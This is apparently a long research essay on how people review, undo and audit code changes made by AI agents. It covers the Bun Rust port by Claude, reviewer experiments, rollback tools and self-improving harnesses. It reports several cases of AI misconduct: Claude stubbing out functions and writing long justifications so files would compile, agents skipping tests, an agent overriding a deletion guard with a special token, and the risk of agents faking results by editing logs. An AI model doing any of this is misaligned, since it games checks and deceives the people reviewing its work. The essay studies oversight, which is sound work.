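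Up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once, and at their fastest they wrote about 1,300 lines a minute. At 500 lines an hour, a person would need about 2,000 hours, roughly a working year, to read the finished change. Sumner compared a lot of the new code with the old side by side, but most of the assurance had to come from other sources.

Much of it came from the tests, which were written in TypeScript and could run unchanged on the new version, whatever language Bun was written in. One platform had about 60,000 tests with nearly 1.4 million individual checks. Sumner merged the rewrite only when every test passed on all platforms, with none deleted or skipped, and he checked by hand that the tests were running. That ruled out the shortcut some of Spotify's agents had taken.

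Sumner also reviewed the instructions before Claude wrote the code. A porting guide, which took about three hours of discussion with Claude, matched patterns in Zig to patterns in Rust. A separate table set out how long each piece of data should stay in memory. Sumner read both documents and tried them on three files before starting on all 1,448. As with a transformation script, a person could check the documents before they were used to produce a million lines of code, but nothing forced the model to follow them.

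For that reason, two more copies of Claude reviewed each change. They saw the diff but none of the author's reasoning, and were instructed to assume that the code was wrong. In one case, the new code used another library to close a connection later but freed the connection's memory immediately, so the library would have accessed memory that was no longer valid. The code compiled and looked plausible, but the reviewers caught the fault before the merge.

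When a mistake kept happening, Sumner changed the process instead of repairing the code by hand. At one stage, Claude was making files compile by replacing functions with empty stand-ins and writing long comments to defend its workarounds. Sumner told the reviewing models to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of justification, and the problem stopped within a few hours.

The rewrite introduced 19 known regressions, all since fixed, and 128 bugs from the last Zig version no longer occur. Claude Code has used the Rust version since June 2026. Willison (2026) found independent evidence of this by searching the installed program, which contained the names of 563 Rust source files.

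Reading every line might not have prevented most of the regressions, because they came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. One of them, in simplified form, was:

```
Zig:   assert(insertStale(file) == index);
Rust:  debug_assert!(insert_stale(file) == index);
```

Zig always runs `insertStale`, which adds a file to the list that Bun's development server uses to refresh a page. Rust omits the `debug_assert!` line from the version that users receive, so the file was never added to the list. A reader comparing the two lines would think the translation was faithful, and the developers' debug version worked correctly.

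Another regression passed all the tests, but a reader could easily have spotted it from a comment in the code. The port set the size of a storage block to 64, and the comment described this value as a stand-in until a later phase. That size lowered the number of long file names that Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, which some real projects exceeded.

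## Do human reviewers judge structured changes better?

A search of preprints posted since June 2025 found no experiment that directly tests whether reviewers judge structured changes better, though one may exist elsewhere. To run one, researchers could plant faults in some of a model's changes and show each change to one group of reviewers as an ordinary diff and to another as a named refactoring, a rule or a list of syntax-tree operations. They would then compare how many faults each group found, how many false alarms it raised and how long its reviews took.

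*NaturalEdit* (2025) comes close to testing this. It describes a tool that lets programmers change code by editing a plain-language summary of it. Users rated how well the tool and a baseline helped them "understand and validate the modified code". But these ratings measure confidence, and people can be confident in a change that is wrong. The cartokit study timed people making maps but did not test whether they could spot planted mistakes.

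The closest evidence comes from older experiments on human-written changes and recent studies of how reviewers handle model-written code in ordinary diffs.

### Splitting a mixed change in two

Structured edits make it easy to keep different kinds of change separate. For example, if a refactoring engine renames a method and a model then fixes a bug by editing the code directly, the team can submit the rename and the fix as separate pull requests. *The effects of change decomposition on code review* (di Biase, Bruntink and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment, using human-written changes, on whether such a split helps reviewers.

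The 28 participants were 12 professional developers and 16 graduate students. Each first added three small features to a Java version of an arcade game, to learn the code. They then reviewed about 100 lines of changes in seven files. The researchers had planted three faults in these changes. One part was a refactoring that moved a method shared by the game's enemies into their parent class, and the other gave one enemy new behaviour. Half the participants received everything in one pull request, and the other half received the two parts separately.

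| Outcome | One mixed pull request (14 people) | Two separate pull requests (14 people) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faults found | 20 | 17 | 0.6 |
| False alarms | 6 | 1 | 0.03 |
| Suggested improvements | 7 | 19 | 0.4 |
| Average review time | 14 min 13 s | 13 min 22 s | 0.66 |

Splitting the change didn't measurably help people find faults or save them time. The group with separate pull requests found 40% of a possible 42 faults, compared with 48% for the group with the mixed change, but that difference could easily be chance. The experiment was too small to rule out a real effect in either direction. With 14 people per group, a difference had to be at least about 0.8 faults per reviewer for the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting it, and reviewers of the mixed change found only 1.4 faults on average.

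Reviewers raised six false alarms about the mixed change and one about the split change. One reviewer of the mixed change, for example, objected that only one class used a certain method, when related classes used it too. The p-value of 0.03 means that a difference this large would arise about 3% of the time if splitting had no effect. But the reported averages imply that six people in the mixed group and one in the split group raised a single false alarm each. Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts, gives a p-value of about 0.08 for those numbers, so the benefit is plausible but not well established.

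This experiment followed up an earlier one, in which 18 computer-science students reviewed some changes whole and others split by topic. The students averaged 9.4 on questions about the split changes and 7.9 on questions about the whole ones. They took 41 minutes on the split changes and 36 on the whole ones, a difference that could be chance. The two experiments had different results on whether splitting makes reviews more accurate, but neither showed that it saves time.

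The changes in the student experiment averaged only 38 lines. Appajodu and Boyapati report in *Scaling Code Reviews* that pull requests at Salesforce regularly exceeded 20 files and 1,000 lines after engineers started using AI coding tools. Splitting changes might help more at that size, but neither experiment tested this.

### Diffs that label or group changes

When a programmer moves a function to another file, an ordinary diff shows a block of deleted lines in one file and a block of added lines in the other. The reviewer has to notice that the blocks match and then look for small differences between them. Ge and colleagues surveyed 35 developers, and 33 agreed that refactorings can slow down the review of other changes.

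That survey appears in *RAID* (Brito and Valente, 2021), which also describes a browser extension built to help with the problem. The extension detects refactorings in a GitHub pull request and adds a button beside each one. Clicking the button on a moved function shows the old and new versions side by side and highlights only the lines that changed during the move. The extension thus reconstructs a label that a refactoring engine could have attached when it made the edit.

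Eight professional developers used RAID for three months on four projects, again to review changes written by people. For a typical moved function, the diff shrank from 14.5 lines to 2. For a function extracted from another, it shrank from 113 lines to 55. All eight developers considered RAID better than GitHub's diff.

These figures measure what the tool displayed, not what reviewers read. Reviewers clicked only 29% of the buttons for moved functions and 13% of those for changed function signatures, the most common refactoring. The study had no comparison group and didn't count faults, so it can't show whether RAID improved anyone's reviewing.

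The labels were also sometimes wrong. Brito and Valente checked 76 moves and extractions by hand and found that 10 were false detections. Structured edits have an advantage here because the engine records the operation it has just performed, while labels added afterwards have to be inferred from the code. But the recorded label doesn't cover other edits that a model makes directly to the same code.

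The strongest measured benefit comes from Critics, the tool that lets a reviewer turn one change into a template and search for others like it. Zhang, Song and Kim write in *Critics* that an ordinary diff makes it hard to tell which other places changed in the same way, and which similar places should have changed but didn't. In their experiment, 12 participants answered questions about repeated changes 47.3% more correctly with Critics than with the Eclipse code editor's diff viewer, and took 31.9% less time. Six engineers at Salesforce tried the tool on their own team's changes, and all of them wanted it in their review software.

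The experiment with Critics supports the idea that reviewers judge many similar edits better when they can see the pattern behind them. But Critics was designed to answer questions like those in the experiment, so the gain is probably smaller for review in general. The reviewers also worked out each template themselves, starting from a change they could see. A reviewer who gets a finished rule from a model skips that step and may understand the pattern less well.

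Diffs that compare syntax trees would be another natural test, since structured edits often work on the tree. We found no experiment on how well reviewers use these diffs.

### How reviewers treat an agent's pull request

Pull requests written by agents seem to need somewhat more discussion than those written by people. Zhong and colleagues analysed 278,790 review conversations and found that human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code than for human-written code. Duma and colleagues found that many AI-generated pull requests received no review, and that automated agents did much of the reviewing on the others. The 11.8% figure therefore covers only changes that people chose to review, and agents may also work on different kinds of tasks than people do.

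Acceptance rates depend heavily on the setting, as the difference between Bloomberg's two campaigns showed. AI may also be making it harder for unfamiliar human contributors to get their work accepted in open-source projects. Afroz and colleagues followed 294 repositories and estimated that the merge rate for one-time contributors was 18.18% lower than it would otherwise have been. The best evidence on review time is still Chen and Stratton's finding that reviews took longer after companies adopted coding agents.

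The findings of Zhong, Duma and Afroz appear in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 239 practitioners. Of the respondents, 78% had reviewed at least ten AI-written pull requests. They imagined a change that had passed its automated checks and rated how likely they were to accept it without asking for more explanation. The table shows the share who answered "likely" or "very likely".

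| Type of change | Written by a person | Written by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk clean-up | 86.2% | 73.6% |
| Documentation | 85.4% | 66.9% |
| Tests for existing behaviour | 79.5% | 61.5% |
| Refactoring with no change in behaviour | 52.3% | 19.7% |
| Performance improvement | 23.0% | 12.1% |
| Complex new feature | 11.7% | 7.5% |
| Security-sensitive code | 8.4% | 5.4% |

The largest drop was for refactorings. Passing tests can't prove that a refactoring leaves behaviour unchanged, so the reviewer has to rely partly on the author's word, and few respondents would trust a model's word. Structured edits have the most to offer here, because a refactoring engine checks preconditions and doesn't depend on what the model claims. Reviewers might accept a rename as readily as a colleague's, or more readily, if they knew that IntelliJ had carried it out, but the survey didn't ask about this.

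The true gap may be smaller than the table shows, because the question about AI always came after the one about people and asked specifically about additional human explanation. Rahman and colleagues therefore treat the differences as upper bounds. The answers also describe what reviewers expect to do rather than what they have done.

Reviewers in the survey also said what makes them postpone or skip an AI-written pull request. The most common reason, chosen by 64.9%, was a vague or generic description. Missing tests for new behaviour and large changes that the author hadn't split up were each chosen by 51.0%. One reviewer wrote that a mechanical change soon takes a lot of effort to review when it is spread over many files, and now asks for broad AI refactorings in smaller stages. A rule or a named refactoring would help with the size of such changes, but a model can still write a vague description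 for it.

Some respondents wanted evidence suited to the type of change. For a database migration, one suggestion was to include the database's plan for running the query, the size of the sample table and a note on how to roll the change back. An edit format with a fixed set of operations could enforce this automatically by rejecting any migration submitted without that evidence. A program could enforce the same requirement on direct edits, but it would first have to recognise which edits were migrations.

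*AuditCoder* (Huang, Zhou and Lyu, 2026) cites a 2026 survey in which 38% of developers found AI-generated code more demanding to review than their colleagues' code. The survey was run by Sonar, which sells code-analysis tools. Huang and colleagues' system records which part of a plan each piece of code implements. On average, 97.25% of a task's final records were complete, but they didn't test whether the records helped reviewers.

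### What developers asked for

*Trust-Calibrated Code Review* (Heander, Sergeyuk and colleagues, 2026) describes a workshop on what would help developers review model-written code. JetBrains, which makes IntelliJ and PyCharm, took part in the study. The 17 participants had all reviewed model-written changes to three or more files. They listed 64 difficulties, sorted them into four groups and voted on which groups were dangerous. Trust received 12 of the 17 votes, lack of control received five, and quality and the user interface received none.

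Agents were hard to trust partly because they often don't explain why they chose a solution, what they assumed or which alternatives they rejected. An agent presents guesses and routine code with the same confidence, so a reviewer can't tell which lines need the most attention and may have to check all of them. It may write code that looks right but uses the wrong version of a library. It may also reverse its position completely when a reviewer challenges it, so its earlier confidence is weak evidence that it was right.

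Heander and colleagues conclude that the central problem is working out how much to trust each part of a change. That conclusion depends partly on which difficulties they left out. When they sorted the difficulties by topic, the most common were broken code, with 13 mentions, and code that didn't match what the user wanted, with eight. They set both aside as problems to solve while the model is writing the code. Another team might reasonably have kept them, since catching broken code is a main purpose of review.

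Seven of the participants returned for a second workshop, where they used paper mock-ups of a code editor to sketch tools. Their sketches led to a workflow with three levels:

- **Overview.** The reviewer sees diagrams of the architecture and data flow, a guided explanation of the change, and how many tokens the model spent on each part. An unusually low or high token count might mean that the model neglected something or made it too complicated.
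- **File analysis.** The tool marks files and lines as riskier if people have rarely changed them in the past. A second model checks the code and gives each area a red, yellow or green light. A "security cage" limits what the agent can do and shows the reviewer those limits.
- **Code snippets.** The tool divides the change into chunks. A chunk is the smallest set of edits that must go in together for the code to compile and the tests to pass. The tool links each chunk to the relevant part of the prompt and of the model's reasoning.

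Suppose an agent fixes the scaling bug in `prepare.py` and also renames a helper function that three other files call. The fix would be one chunk. The new function name and all the updated calls would be another, because applying only some of them would break the program. The reviewer could accept the fix and reject the rename. This resembles the split in di Biase's experiment, but a program would divide the edits by their dependencies instead of their purpose. Two changes with different purposes would stay in one chunk if they depended on each other.

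The researchers turned the sketches into a partly interactive prototype and showed an animation of it to survey respondents. They received 97 responses but discarded 54 that appeared to come from language models. Of the remaining 43 people, 35% had taken part in the earlier workshops. They gave the snippet level an average of 3.91 on a five-point scale, file analysis 3.69 and the overview 3.50. Compared with their current tools, 63% expected to spend less effort on review, and 52% expected to spend less on judging how far to trust the code. None of them had used the prototype on a real change.

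Nearly everything the developers designed works on direct edits. They wanted a clearer view of what the model had written, and their designs don't limit the kinds of edit it can make. The one restriction, the security cage, limits what the agent can do on the computer. It drew the most scepticism in the survey, where respondents pointed out that teams usually set such limits when they configure the agent. The designs suggest that reviewers may care more about the structure of what they read than about how the model submitted it.

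### Less to read, but perhaps less scrutiny

Structure can help reviewers by reducing the number of lines they have to read, which leaves more time for the difficult ones. But a tidy presentation can also make a change look as if it needs little attention. For example, a reviewer who sees "Rename" beside 40 altered files may not open any of them.

The reviewers of the mixed change in di Biase's experiment found 48% of the planted faults. As a rough calculation, suppose a tool folds away the parts of a change it classifies as safe, and those parts contain 10% of the faults. A reviewer who never opens them must find 53% of the faults in the rest to match that 48% overall (0.48/0.9). If the folded parts contain 30% of the faults, the reviewer must find 69% of the faults in the rest.

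Researchers have measured the first effect in several ways. RAID cut the number of displayed lines, and Critics cut the time people needed to answer questions. Nobody seems to have measured whether reviewers miss more faults because a change arrives as a structured edit. The closest experiments tested other kinds of help and other labels.

One study gave expert developers reviews written by a language model. According to *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), the reviews redirected the developers' attention. The developers found additional minor problems but no additional serious ones, and they saved no time. The same source describes an industrial study of 4,335 pull requests, in which developers acted on many automated comments but pull requests took longer on average to close.

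Aðalsteinsson, Magnússon and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance*, cite earlier evidence that automatically highlighting lines can make reviewers miss other important parts of the code. They therefore built two versions of an assistant at the software company WirelessCar. One summarised the change and pointed out possible problems before the review began, while the other only answered the reviewer's questions. Ten developers each reviewed one pull request with each version. They generally preferred getting the summary first, especially for large or unfamiliar changes. The study collected opinions but didn't count missed faults, so the version they preferred may also narrow their attention.

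Labels can also make reviewers slower. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 32 practitioners as they reviewed four Python files of about 77 lines each. People had written all the code, but the researchers labelled some passages as the work of a fictional AI tool. Each passage carried the label for some participants and not for others. Participants looked at passages for longer when they were labelled, by as much as 15 seconds (60%) on one 25-line passage.

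Many participants said they reviewed the labelled code more thoroughly, but the length of their eye movements, which the researchers used to judge how closely they were reading, didn't change. This is a reason for caution about the surveys above, which rely on reviewers' accounts of their own habits. The researchers planted faults to make the task realistic but didn't record how many people found them, so it's unclear whether the extra time was useful.

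The labels also included the prompt that had supposedly produced the code, and 14 participants used it in their review. Some treated it as documentation, while others repeatedly compared it with the code to check that they matched. Reviewers would probably use a statement of intent beside an edit in similar ways. A label such as "Rename, checked by IntelliJ" could have the opposite effect from the AI label and make reviewers spend less time looking at the code. That would save time, but reviewers could miss the engine's mistakes.

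Detecting a loss of scrutiny would take a much larger experiment than any of these. Each group would need about 200 people if structured edits reduced the faults found by about 0.2 per reviewer, roughly the difference between di Biase's two groups, and results varied from person to person as much as they did in that study. That number would probably be lower if everyone reviewed some changes in each form, as the 18 students did.

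## Are structured edits easier to undo?

When a reviewer misses a mistake, the damage depends partly on how easily someone can undo the change. People use "rollback" for three different things. Restoring a snapshot puts back a saved copy of an earlier state. Applying an inverse operation reverses one change and leaves the rest alone. Compensation takes a new action to make up for effects outside the files, such as refunding a payment.

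Git provides snapshots for both direct and structured edits, so if structured edits are easier to undo, it must be because of inverse operations or compensation.

### Undoing one change and keeping the next

Restoring a snapshot also removes any good work done since. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) describes a test in which two successive edits changed separate paragraphs of the same file, and the aim was to undo the earlier one. Restoring the whole file erased the later edit as well. A three-way merge, which compares two versions with a common ancestor, kept it. When both edits changed the same line, the guarded methods made no changes.

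Git's `revert` command uses a merge of this kind. It turns an old commit's added lines into deletions and its deleted lines into additions, then merges the result into the current files. *Decentralized Collaborative Knowledge Management using Git* (2018) describes the same procedure for shared data, with conflicts resolved as in an ordinary merge. So direct edits also have inverses, and a diff already contains the old text needed to construct them.

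*EvoUndo* (Sah, Jain and colleagues, 2026) tested using typed operations to undo changes that a model makes to an agent's own settings, tools and other parts of its harness. One example sets `timeout_sec` to 60. Undoing this requires knowing whether the old value was, say, 30, or whether the setting didn't exist and should be deleted. The model therefore writes two short programs from a fixed list of operations, one to save the old state before the change and one to restore it.

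In 300 tasks, a second, legitimate change followed the first. The system had to undo the first and keep the second.

| Method | Second change in a different part of the harness | Second change in the same part |
|---|---|---|
| Restore a full snapshot | 0 of 300 | 0 of 300 |
| Restore only the values that the first change touched | 300 of 300 | 159 of 300 |
| Run the inverse that the model wrote | 243 of 300 | 131 of 300 |

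A full snapshot was bound to fail this test. More importantly, the model's inverses never succeeded where restoring the saved values failed. Sah and colleagues intended the inverses for state that a program can't simply save and restore, but this test didn't include such cases. Both selective methods had trouble when the two changes affected the same part, such as two items in one ordered list.

Undoing an edit seems to depend mostly on saving the old values and knowing which ones to restore. A structured edit can help by identifying its target in advance. With a direct edit, a program can find which values to restore by comparing the state before and after.

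### When one edit depends on another

Suppose edit A adds a function that limits extreme values, and edit B starts using it in another file:

```
Edit A, prepare.py
+ def clip(x):
+     return x.clip(-5, 5)

Edit B, train.py
+ from prepare import clip
- model.fit(x_train)
+ model.fit(clip(x_train))
```

A week later, somebody decides that edit A was a mistake and reverts it. Git finds no conflict because edit B changed a different file, so it removes the function. Now `train.py` crashes when it tries to import `clip`.

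Typed operations don't prevent this. If the agent had submitted edit A as an operation that inserts `prepare.py::clip`, the inverse would remove `prepare.py::clip`. `prepare.py` would still be valid Python, so CodeStruct's syntax check would pass, but `train.py` would crash in the same way.

A refactoring engine is better at undoing a rename. Suppose edit A had instead renamed an existing function from `limit` to `clip`, and edit B had then added a call to `clip`. Reverting edit A's patch would restore the old name only in the places that edit A had changed, so the new call would break. If the engine renames `clip` back to `limit` in the current program, it updates the new call too. This advantage of structured edits depends on running the inverse on the current program. Replaying the old log without edit A would break the new call, just as reverting the patch does.

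For most other edits, the person reverting edit A needs to know that edit B relies on it. Pijul, a version-control system, records dependencies between changes. According to Pijul's documentation, a user can remove a change from the log only together with every change that depends on it. If Pijul had recorded that edit B depends on edit A, the user could not remove edit A alone. The user could remove both edits, or first change `train.py` so that it no longer needed the function.

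This protection depends on the accuracy of the recorded links. *The Impact of Systematic Edits in History Slicing* (2019) distinguishes textual dependencies from build dependencies, where the program builds with one change only if the other is present. Edits A and B have no lines in common, so a tool that checked only the text would miss the connection. Recording too many links also causes problems. In *Dependency Removal*, a discussion on Pijul's forum, one user asks about removing patches that others depend on "inadvertently". Another, who wrote a script to display the dependencies, says that following them backwards is "a big mess".

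An agent that names the functions it edits could store the link between `train.py` and `prepare.py::clip` as it works. A program could also find the link by parsing the files after a direct edit, so storing it is mostly a convenience. Neither method would reveal that a model saved on disk had been trained on clipped data.

Undoing a typed operation also requires some care when later operations have changed the same value. *Baseline* (2025) calculates the inverse of the old operation and adjusts it for all later operations. Suppose one edit raises the number of copies of a service from three to five, and a later edit raises it to eight. Undoing the first edit should leave the number at eight, because restoring it to three would overwrite the second edit.

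*From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026) uses recorded dependencies to repair an agent's memory. When a stored fact turns out to be wrong, the system follows these dependencies to the plans, actions and answers that may have relied on it. It checks which of these have independent support and replays only the affected steps that matter for the answer. The wrong fact stays in the records for auditing, but the agent can no longer retrieve it.

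### Refusing to commit when the files have changed

A change is easiest to undo before it reaches the shared files. *REVGUARD* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents a system built on this idea for documents in LaTeX, a text format widely used for scientific papers. In their example, an agent reads a file to change a paper's title. While it works, a co-author revises a section. The agent then overwrites the file with its earlier copy, changing only the title, and the co-author's revision is lost. The paper still compiles and has the right title, so there is no sign of a problem.

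RevGuard handles an edit in five steps:

1. The agent reads the files, and the system notes their version.
2. One model turns the user's instruction into a contract, and a second model reviews it. Fixed code then removes certain conflicts and installs the final contract. For a new title, the contract might allow changes to `main.tex` only, set a limit of two changed lines, and list the author's name and two section labels as text that must survive exactly.
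3. The agent stages its edit, which means submitting it without yet changing the shared files. From this point, it can't loosen the contract.
4. A preview checks the staged edit against the contract. It also produces an identifier based on the starting version, the contract and the staged text.
5. The agent commits the edit using that identifier. If the files have changed since the preview, the system refuses, and the agent has to refresh its copy or give up the edit.

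The contract controls where and how much the agent may write, but not what it writes. RevGuard therefore puts a direct edit inside a structured boundary. Its rollback discards a staged edit, so undoing a mistake found after the commit would still require ordinary version control.

In the main test, GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 made 144 attempts at 12 editing tasks. For each task, the researchers prepared a fault, such as losing text that should have been kept. None of these faults reached the final files, and the models completed the requested edit in 136 attempts.

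The other eight attempts failed. In three, GPT-5 mini wrote a citation command incorrectly, but the document still compiled. Claude Haiku twice ran out of steps before committing. One agent noticed a fault and abandoned its edit, which was safe but left the work unfinished. In the last two cases, the contract protected a line containing the old title, although the user had asked to replace that title. One agent refused to make the edit, and the other left the old title in a comment.

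A larger test compared contracts with less restricted methods on 30 other tasks. The Git comparison came later, at a reviewer's request.

| Method | Requested edit completed | Planted faults committed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-file replacement | 8 of 179 | 0 |
| Exact patch without a guard | 46 of 180 | 132 |
| Patch tied to the file's content | 57 of 180 | 120 |
| Git three-way merge | 53 of 180 | 123 |
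| Contract from one model | 161 of 180 | 0 |
| Contract reviewed by a second model | 151 of 180 | 0 |

Git correctly handled all 36 attempts at the tasks about concurrent changes. Its faults came from tasks that tested other limits, such as which files the agent could edit or which text had to be preserved. Git had no information about those limits, so it merged the faulty edits cleanly. The comparison doesn't show that Git is bad at merging, but it is a good reason not to treat a clean merge as approval.

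Chen and colleagues also tested the contracts on the kinds of faults they were designed to stop. They tested only small, local edits to LaTeX documents, and a contract for a change across a large program would be much harder to write. Even for these small edits, having a second model review the contract didn't improve the completion rate.

### Repairing only part of a program

AuditCoder, Huang and colleagues' system for linking code to a plan, divides code by task instead of by file. Before writing any code, it breaks the problem into a graph of units, each with an identifier, a goal and an interface. Every function and every line of connecting code belongs to exactly one unit.

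When a test fails, AuditCoder applies fixed rules to the error and earlier check results to choose a unit, or a branch of the graph, to repair. For example, if the unit that tracks the days covered by a seven-day pass dropped the first day too early, AuditCoder would have a model rewrite that unit and reuse the others unchanged. It then reruns all the checks, because a change to one unit can affect those that use its output. It keeps the new version only if the results improve.

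AuditCoder's first attempt failed on 52 of 200 programming problems. In eight of these, it couldn't identify a suitable part to repair, so it left the program unchanged. It attempted 44 repairs and kept 30, all of which passed the hidden tests. It rolled back the other 14.

All 14 rollbacks restored the assembled program, the code of each unit and the check results. Huang and colleagues compared only these three things, so the audit doesn't establish that the plan and the rest of the system's state were restored too. For each rollback, the system restored an ordinary snapshot it had saved. The task graph's contribution was to limit what each repair could change.

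Even with that limit, the repairs that AuditCoder kept changed about 56% of the lines in the final program, although the chosen scope averaged 22% of the units in the graph. In a separate test with 100 planted faults, AuditCoder repaired 85, nearly as many as two systems without such boundaries, which repaired 86 and 87.

### Rebuilding an agent's state from its log

Most agents keep a log alongside their work. *The Log is the Agent* (Nakajima, 2026) proposes making the log the primary record and deriving everything else from it. Its system, ActiveGraph, adds each goal, rule change, model response and tool call to the end of the log as an event, and never alters old events. It finds the current state by starting with nothing and applying the events in order.

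An event can also record which event caused it, so a reader can trace a claim in a finished report back to the model request that produced it. Someone who finds a bad event can follow these links to see what came from it. Similarly, a link between edits A and B would have let the person reverting edit A see the connection beforehand.

Models can give different answers to the same request, so ActiveGraph stores each answer and reuses it during replay. This also reduces the model calls needed to fork a run, which means copying the log up to a chosen event and continuing differently from there. If a user changes a setting at step 150 of a 200-step run, the fork reuses the first 149 steps without repeating their model calls.

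A fork can remove an early mistake, but the agent then has to redo the work after the fork, including the good parts, and may not do them as well the second time. The original run remains available for comparison.

Nakajima demonstrates the design with an investment report on three sample companies. The run has 671 events and 103 model calls, and anyone can reproduce it offline from recorded answers. This shows that the mechanism works on the example, but he didn't test whether agents perform tasks better with it, and he leaves self-improving agents to future work. ActiveGraph has no way yet to shorten a long log, so it would have to replay a run of a million events in full.

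### What coding agents' checkpoints cover

Coding agents in everyday use mostly rely on snapshots to undo edits, and many of these snapshots leave out changes made through the shell, the command line where agents run programs. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code saves a checkpoint before each user prompt, and the user can restore the code, the conversation or both. The checkpoint covers only edits made with Claude's file-editing tools, so rewinding doesn't undo changes made by shell commands. Checkpoints also miss most edits by subagents, the helper agents that Claude starts for part of a job. By default, Claude Code deletes the file snapshots about 30 days after the session last saved one, and Anthropic tells users to keep using Git for permanent history.

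The code editor VS Code has similar limits. Microsoft's *Review and revert agent changes* explains that restoring a checkpoint puts back the affected files and removes the later conversation. Restoring one doesn't reverse completed terminal commands, network requests or deployments.

In May 2026, the documentation for GitHub's Copilot CLI, an agent that runs in a terminal, said that rewinding restored the entire workspace, including files changed by shell commands. It said rewinding also erased the user's own edits and deleted any new files. By September, the documentation described a narrower method that restores only the files Copilot changed. This method skips a file if its contents no longer match what Copilot last wrote, a precaution much like RevGuard's refusal to commit. But the same page still warned that rewinding reverts everything, so a user couldn't tell from it what would happen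 to changes made by shell commands.

These gaps can make a structured edit harder to undo than a direct one. If Claude fixes the scaling bug with its editing tool, rewinding restores the old line. But if it runs an ast-grep rule from the shell and changes 300 files, rewinding restores none of them. A Git commit made beforehand would let the user undo either change.

### Effects outside the files

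Suppose an agent updates a remote database and writes a report on what it changed. Restoring the files removes the report but leaves the database altered. *Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combines snapshots with compensation to undo both.

Planarian runs the agent in an isolated sandbox and takes snapshots of its files and running programs. Database requests pass through a separate program, the proxy. Before a request changes or deletes any rows, the proxy saves their contents. It then carries out the request and records which rows were affected. These steps form a single database transaction, so either all of them take effect or none do. To roll back, the proxy undoes the requests in reverse order, restoring old rows and deleting new ones. Planarian then restores the sandbox.

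The proxy lets a request run only if it has a way to compensate for the effects. Here, restricting the form of requests allows a stronger undo than Git's, because the proxy can prepare a reversal only for operations it can interpret. It couldn't do that for an arbitrary script that contacted an outside service.

In a test with 50 database tasks, Planarian added 3% to the completion time. The test did not measure how well it recovered from real mistakes. The prototype supports compensation only for SQL databases, and Guo and colleagues assume that nobody else is changing the same data. If another user updated a row in the meantime, restoring its old contents could erase that update.

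*Revisable by Design* (2026) traces compensation to the 1987 "saga" pattern in database research and applies it to agents. It calls an action compensable if nothing can reverse it exactly but a further action leaves things in an acceptable state. An action is irreversible if no such remedy exists or the remedy costs too much.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that an agent restored to an earlier checkpoint may repeat an action that has already taken effect. If it paid an invoice after the checkpoint, for example, it might pay it again. The system therefore needs a record of outside actions that survives the rollback. Few systems seem prepared for such problems. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory and other state over time, found that only 27 of 435 works offered any rollback mechanism.

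Some actions have effects that none of these methods can undo. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of sending an email. The agent can send a correction, but the recipient may already have acted on the first message.

Reverting a code change does not restore data that the change deleted. Suppose a database migration removes the column that holds customers' phone numbers, and no backup exists. Reverting the commit restores the old code, and a reverse migration can recreate the column, but the column will be empty. This happens whether the model wrote the migration as ordinary code or chose an operation named `DropColumn`. However, the named operation makes it easy for a program to recognise the deletion and require a backup before the migration runs.

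## Do logged edits make self-modifying systems auditable?

Most of the checks described so far depend on somebody reading a change before it takes effect. A system that edits its own prompts, tools or training code can make hundreds of changes in a few days, and often nobody reads them unless something goes wrong. Anyone who checks those changes later has to rely on the log. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) compares more than a dozen systems that rewrite their own harness, and recommends keeping the grading scripts and logs in read-only storage because an agent that could edit them could fake its results.

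Protecting a log keeps it honest, but an auditor also needs it to contain the right things.

### A prediction attached to every edit

Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Harness Engineering*, designed an unusually thorough record. Their system, AHE, improves a coding agent's harness over repeated rounds while the model, GPT-5.4, stays the same. It keeps seven types of component in separate files: the system prompt, tool descriptions, tool code, middleware (code that runs between the agent's steps), skills (instructions the agent loads when relevant), helper-agent settings, and long-term memory. The starting harness has little more than one tool, which runs shell commands.

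A round has four main steps:

1. The coding agent attempts every task twice.
2. The system compares the results with the predictions from the previous round and reverts the edits it rejects.
3. A second agent reads the transcripts and reports why tasks failed or succeeded.
4. A third agent edits the harness, commits each logical change to Git separately and writes a change manifest.

In the manifest, the editing agent states which failure each change addresses, which files it altered and why it chose that type of component. It also lists the tasks it expects to fix and the tasks it might break. One entry looked roughly like this, leaving out some fields:

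```
files:            tools/shell_tools/run_shell_command.py
level:            tool implementation
failure pattern:  agent gets a correct result, then deletes it while tidying up
change:           refuse commands that would delete a verified result
predicted fixes:  path-tracing, configure-git-webserver,
                  polyglot-rust-c, large-scale-text-editing
```

In the path-tracing task, the coding agent had to render an image. In both attempts it produced the right image but then deleted it in a final clean-up. Both attempts passed after the edit.

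Somebody investigating this guard can follow its whole development in the same file's Git history, with a stated reason at each step. The coding agent could override the guard by adding a special token to a command, and in another task it did so to delete a web page it had just deployed correctly. The editing agent closed that loophole three rounds after adding the guard.

After ten rounds and about 32 hours, the success rate on the 89 command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2 had risen from 69.7% to 77.0%. OpenAI's Codex, a harness designed by people, scored 71.9%. Lin and colleagues chose the best round using the same 89 tasks, so part of the gain may be luck. The finished harness also raised the scores of models from three other families on those tasks by 5.1 to 10.1 percentage points. On the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, it solved two more than the starting harness (75.6% versus 75.2%)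 and used 12% fewer tokens.

### Forty regressions that the manifests missed

Each manifest contains predictions that Lin and colleagues could check against the next round's results. Precision here is the share of predictions that came true, and recall is the share of actual changes that the agent had predicted.

| Prediction | Precision | Precision by chance | Recall | Recall by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
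| This task will start passing | 33.7% | 6.5% | 51.4% | 10.6% |
| This task may start failing | 11.8% | 5.6% | 11.1% | 5.4% |

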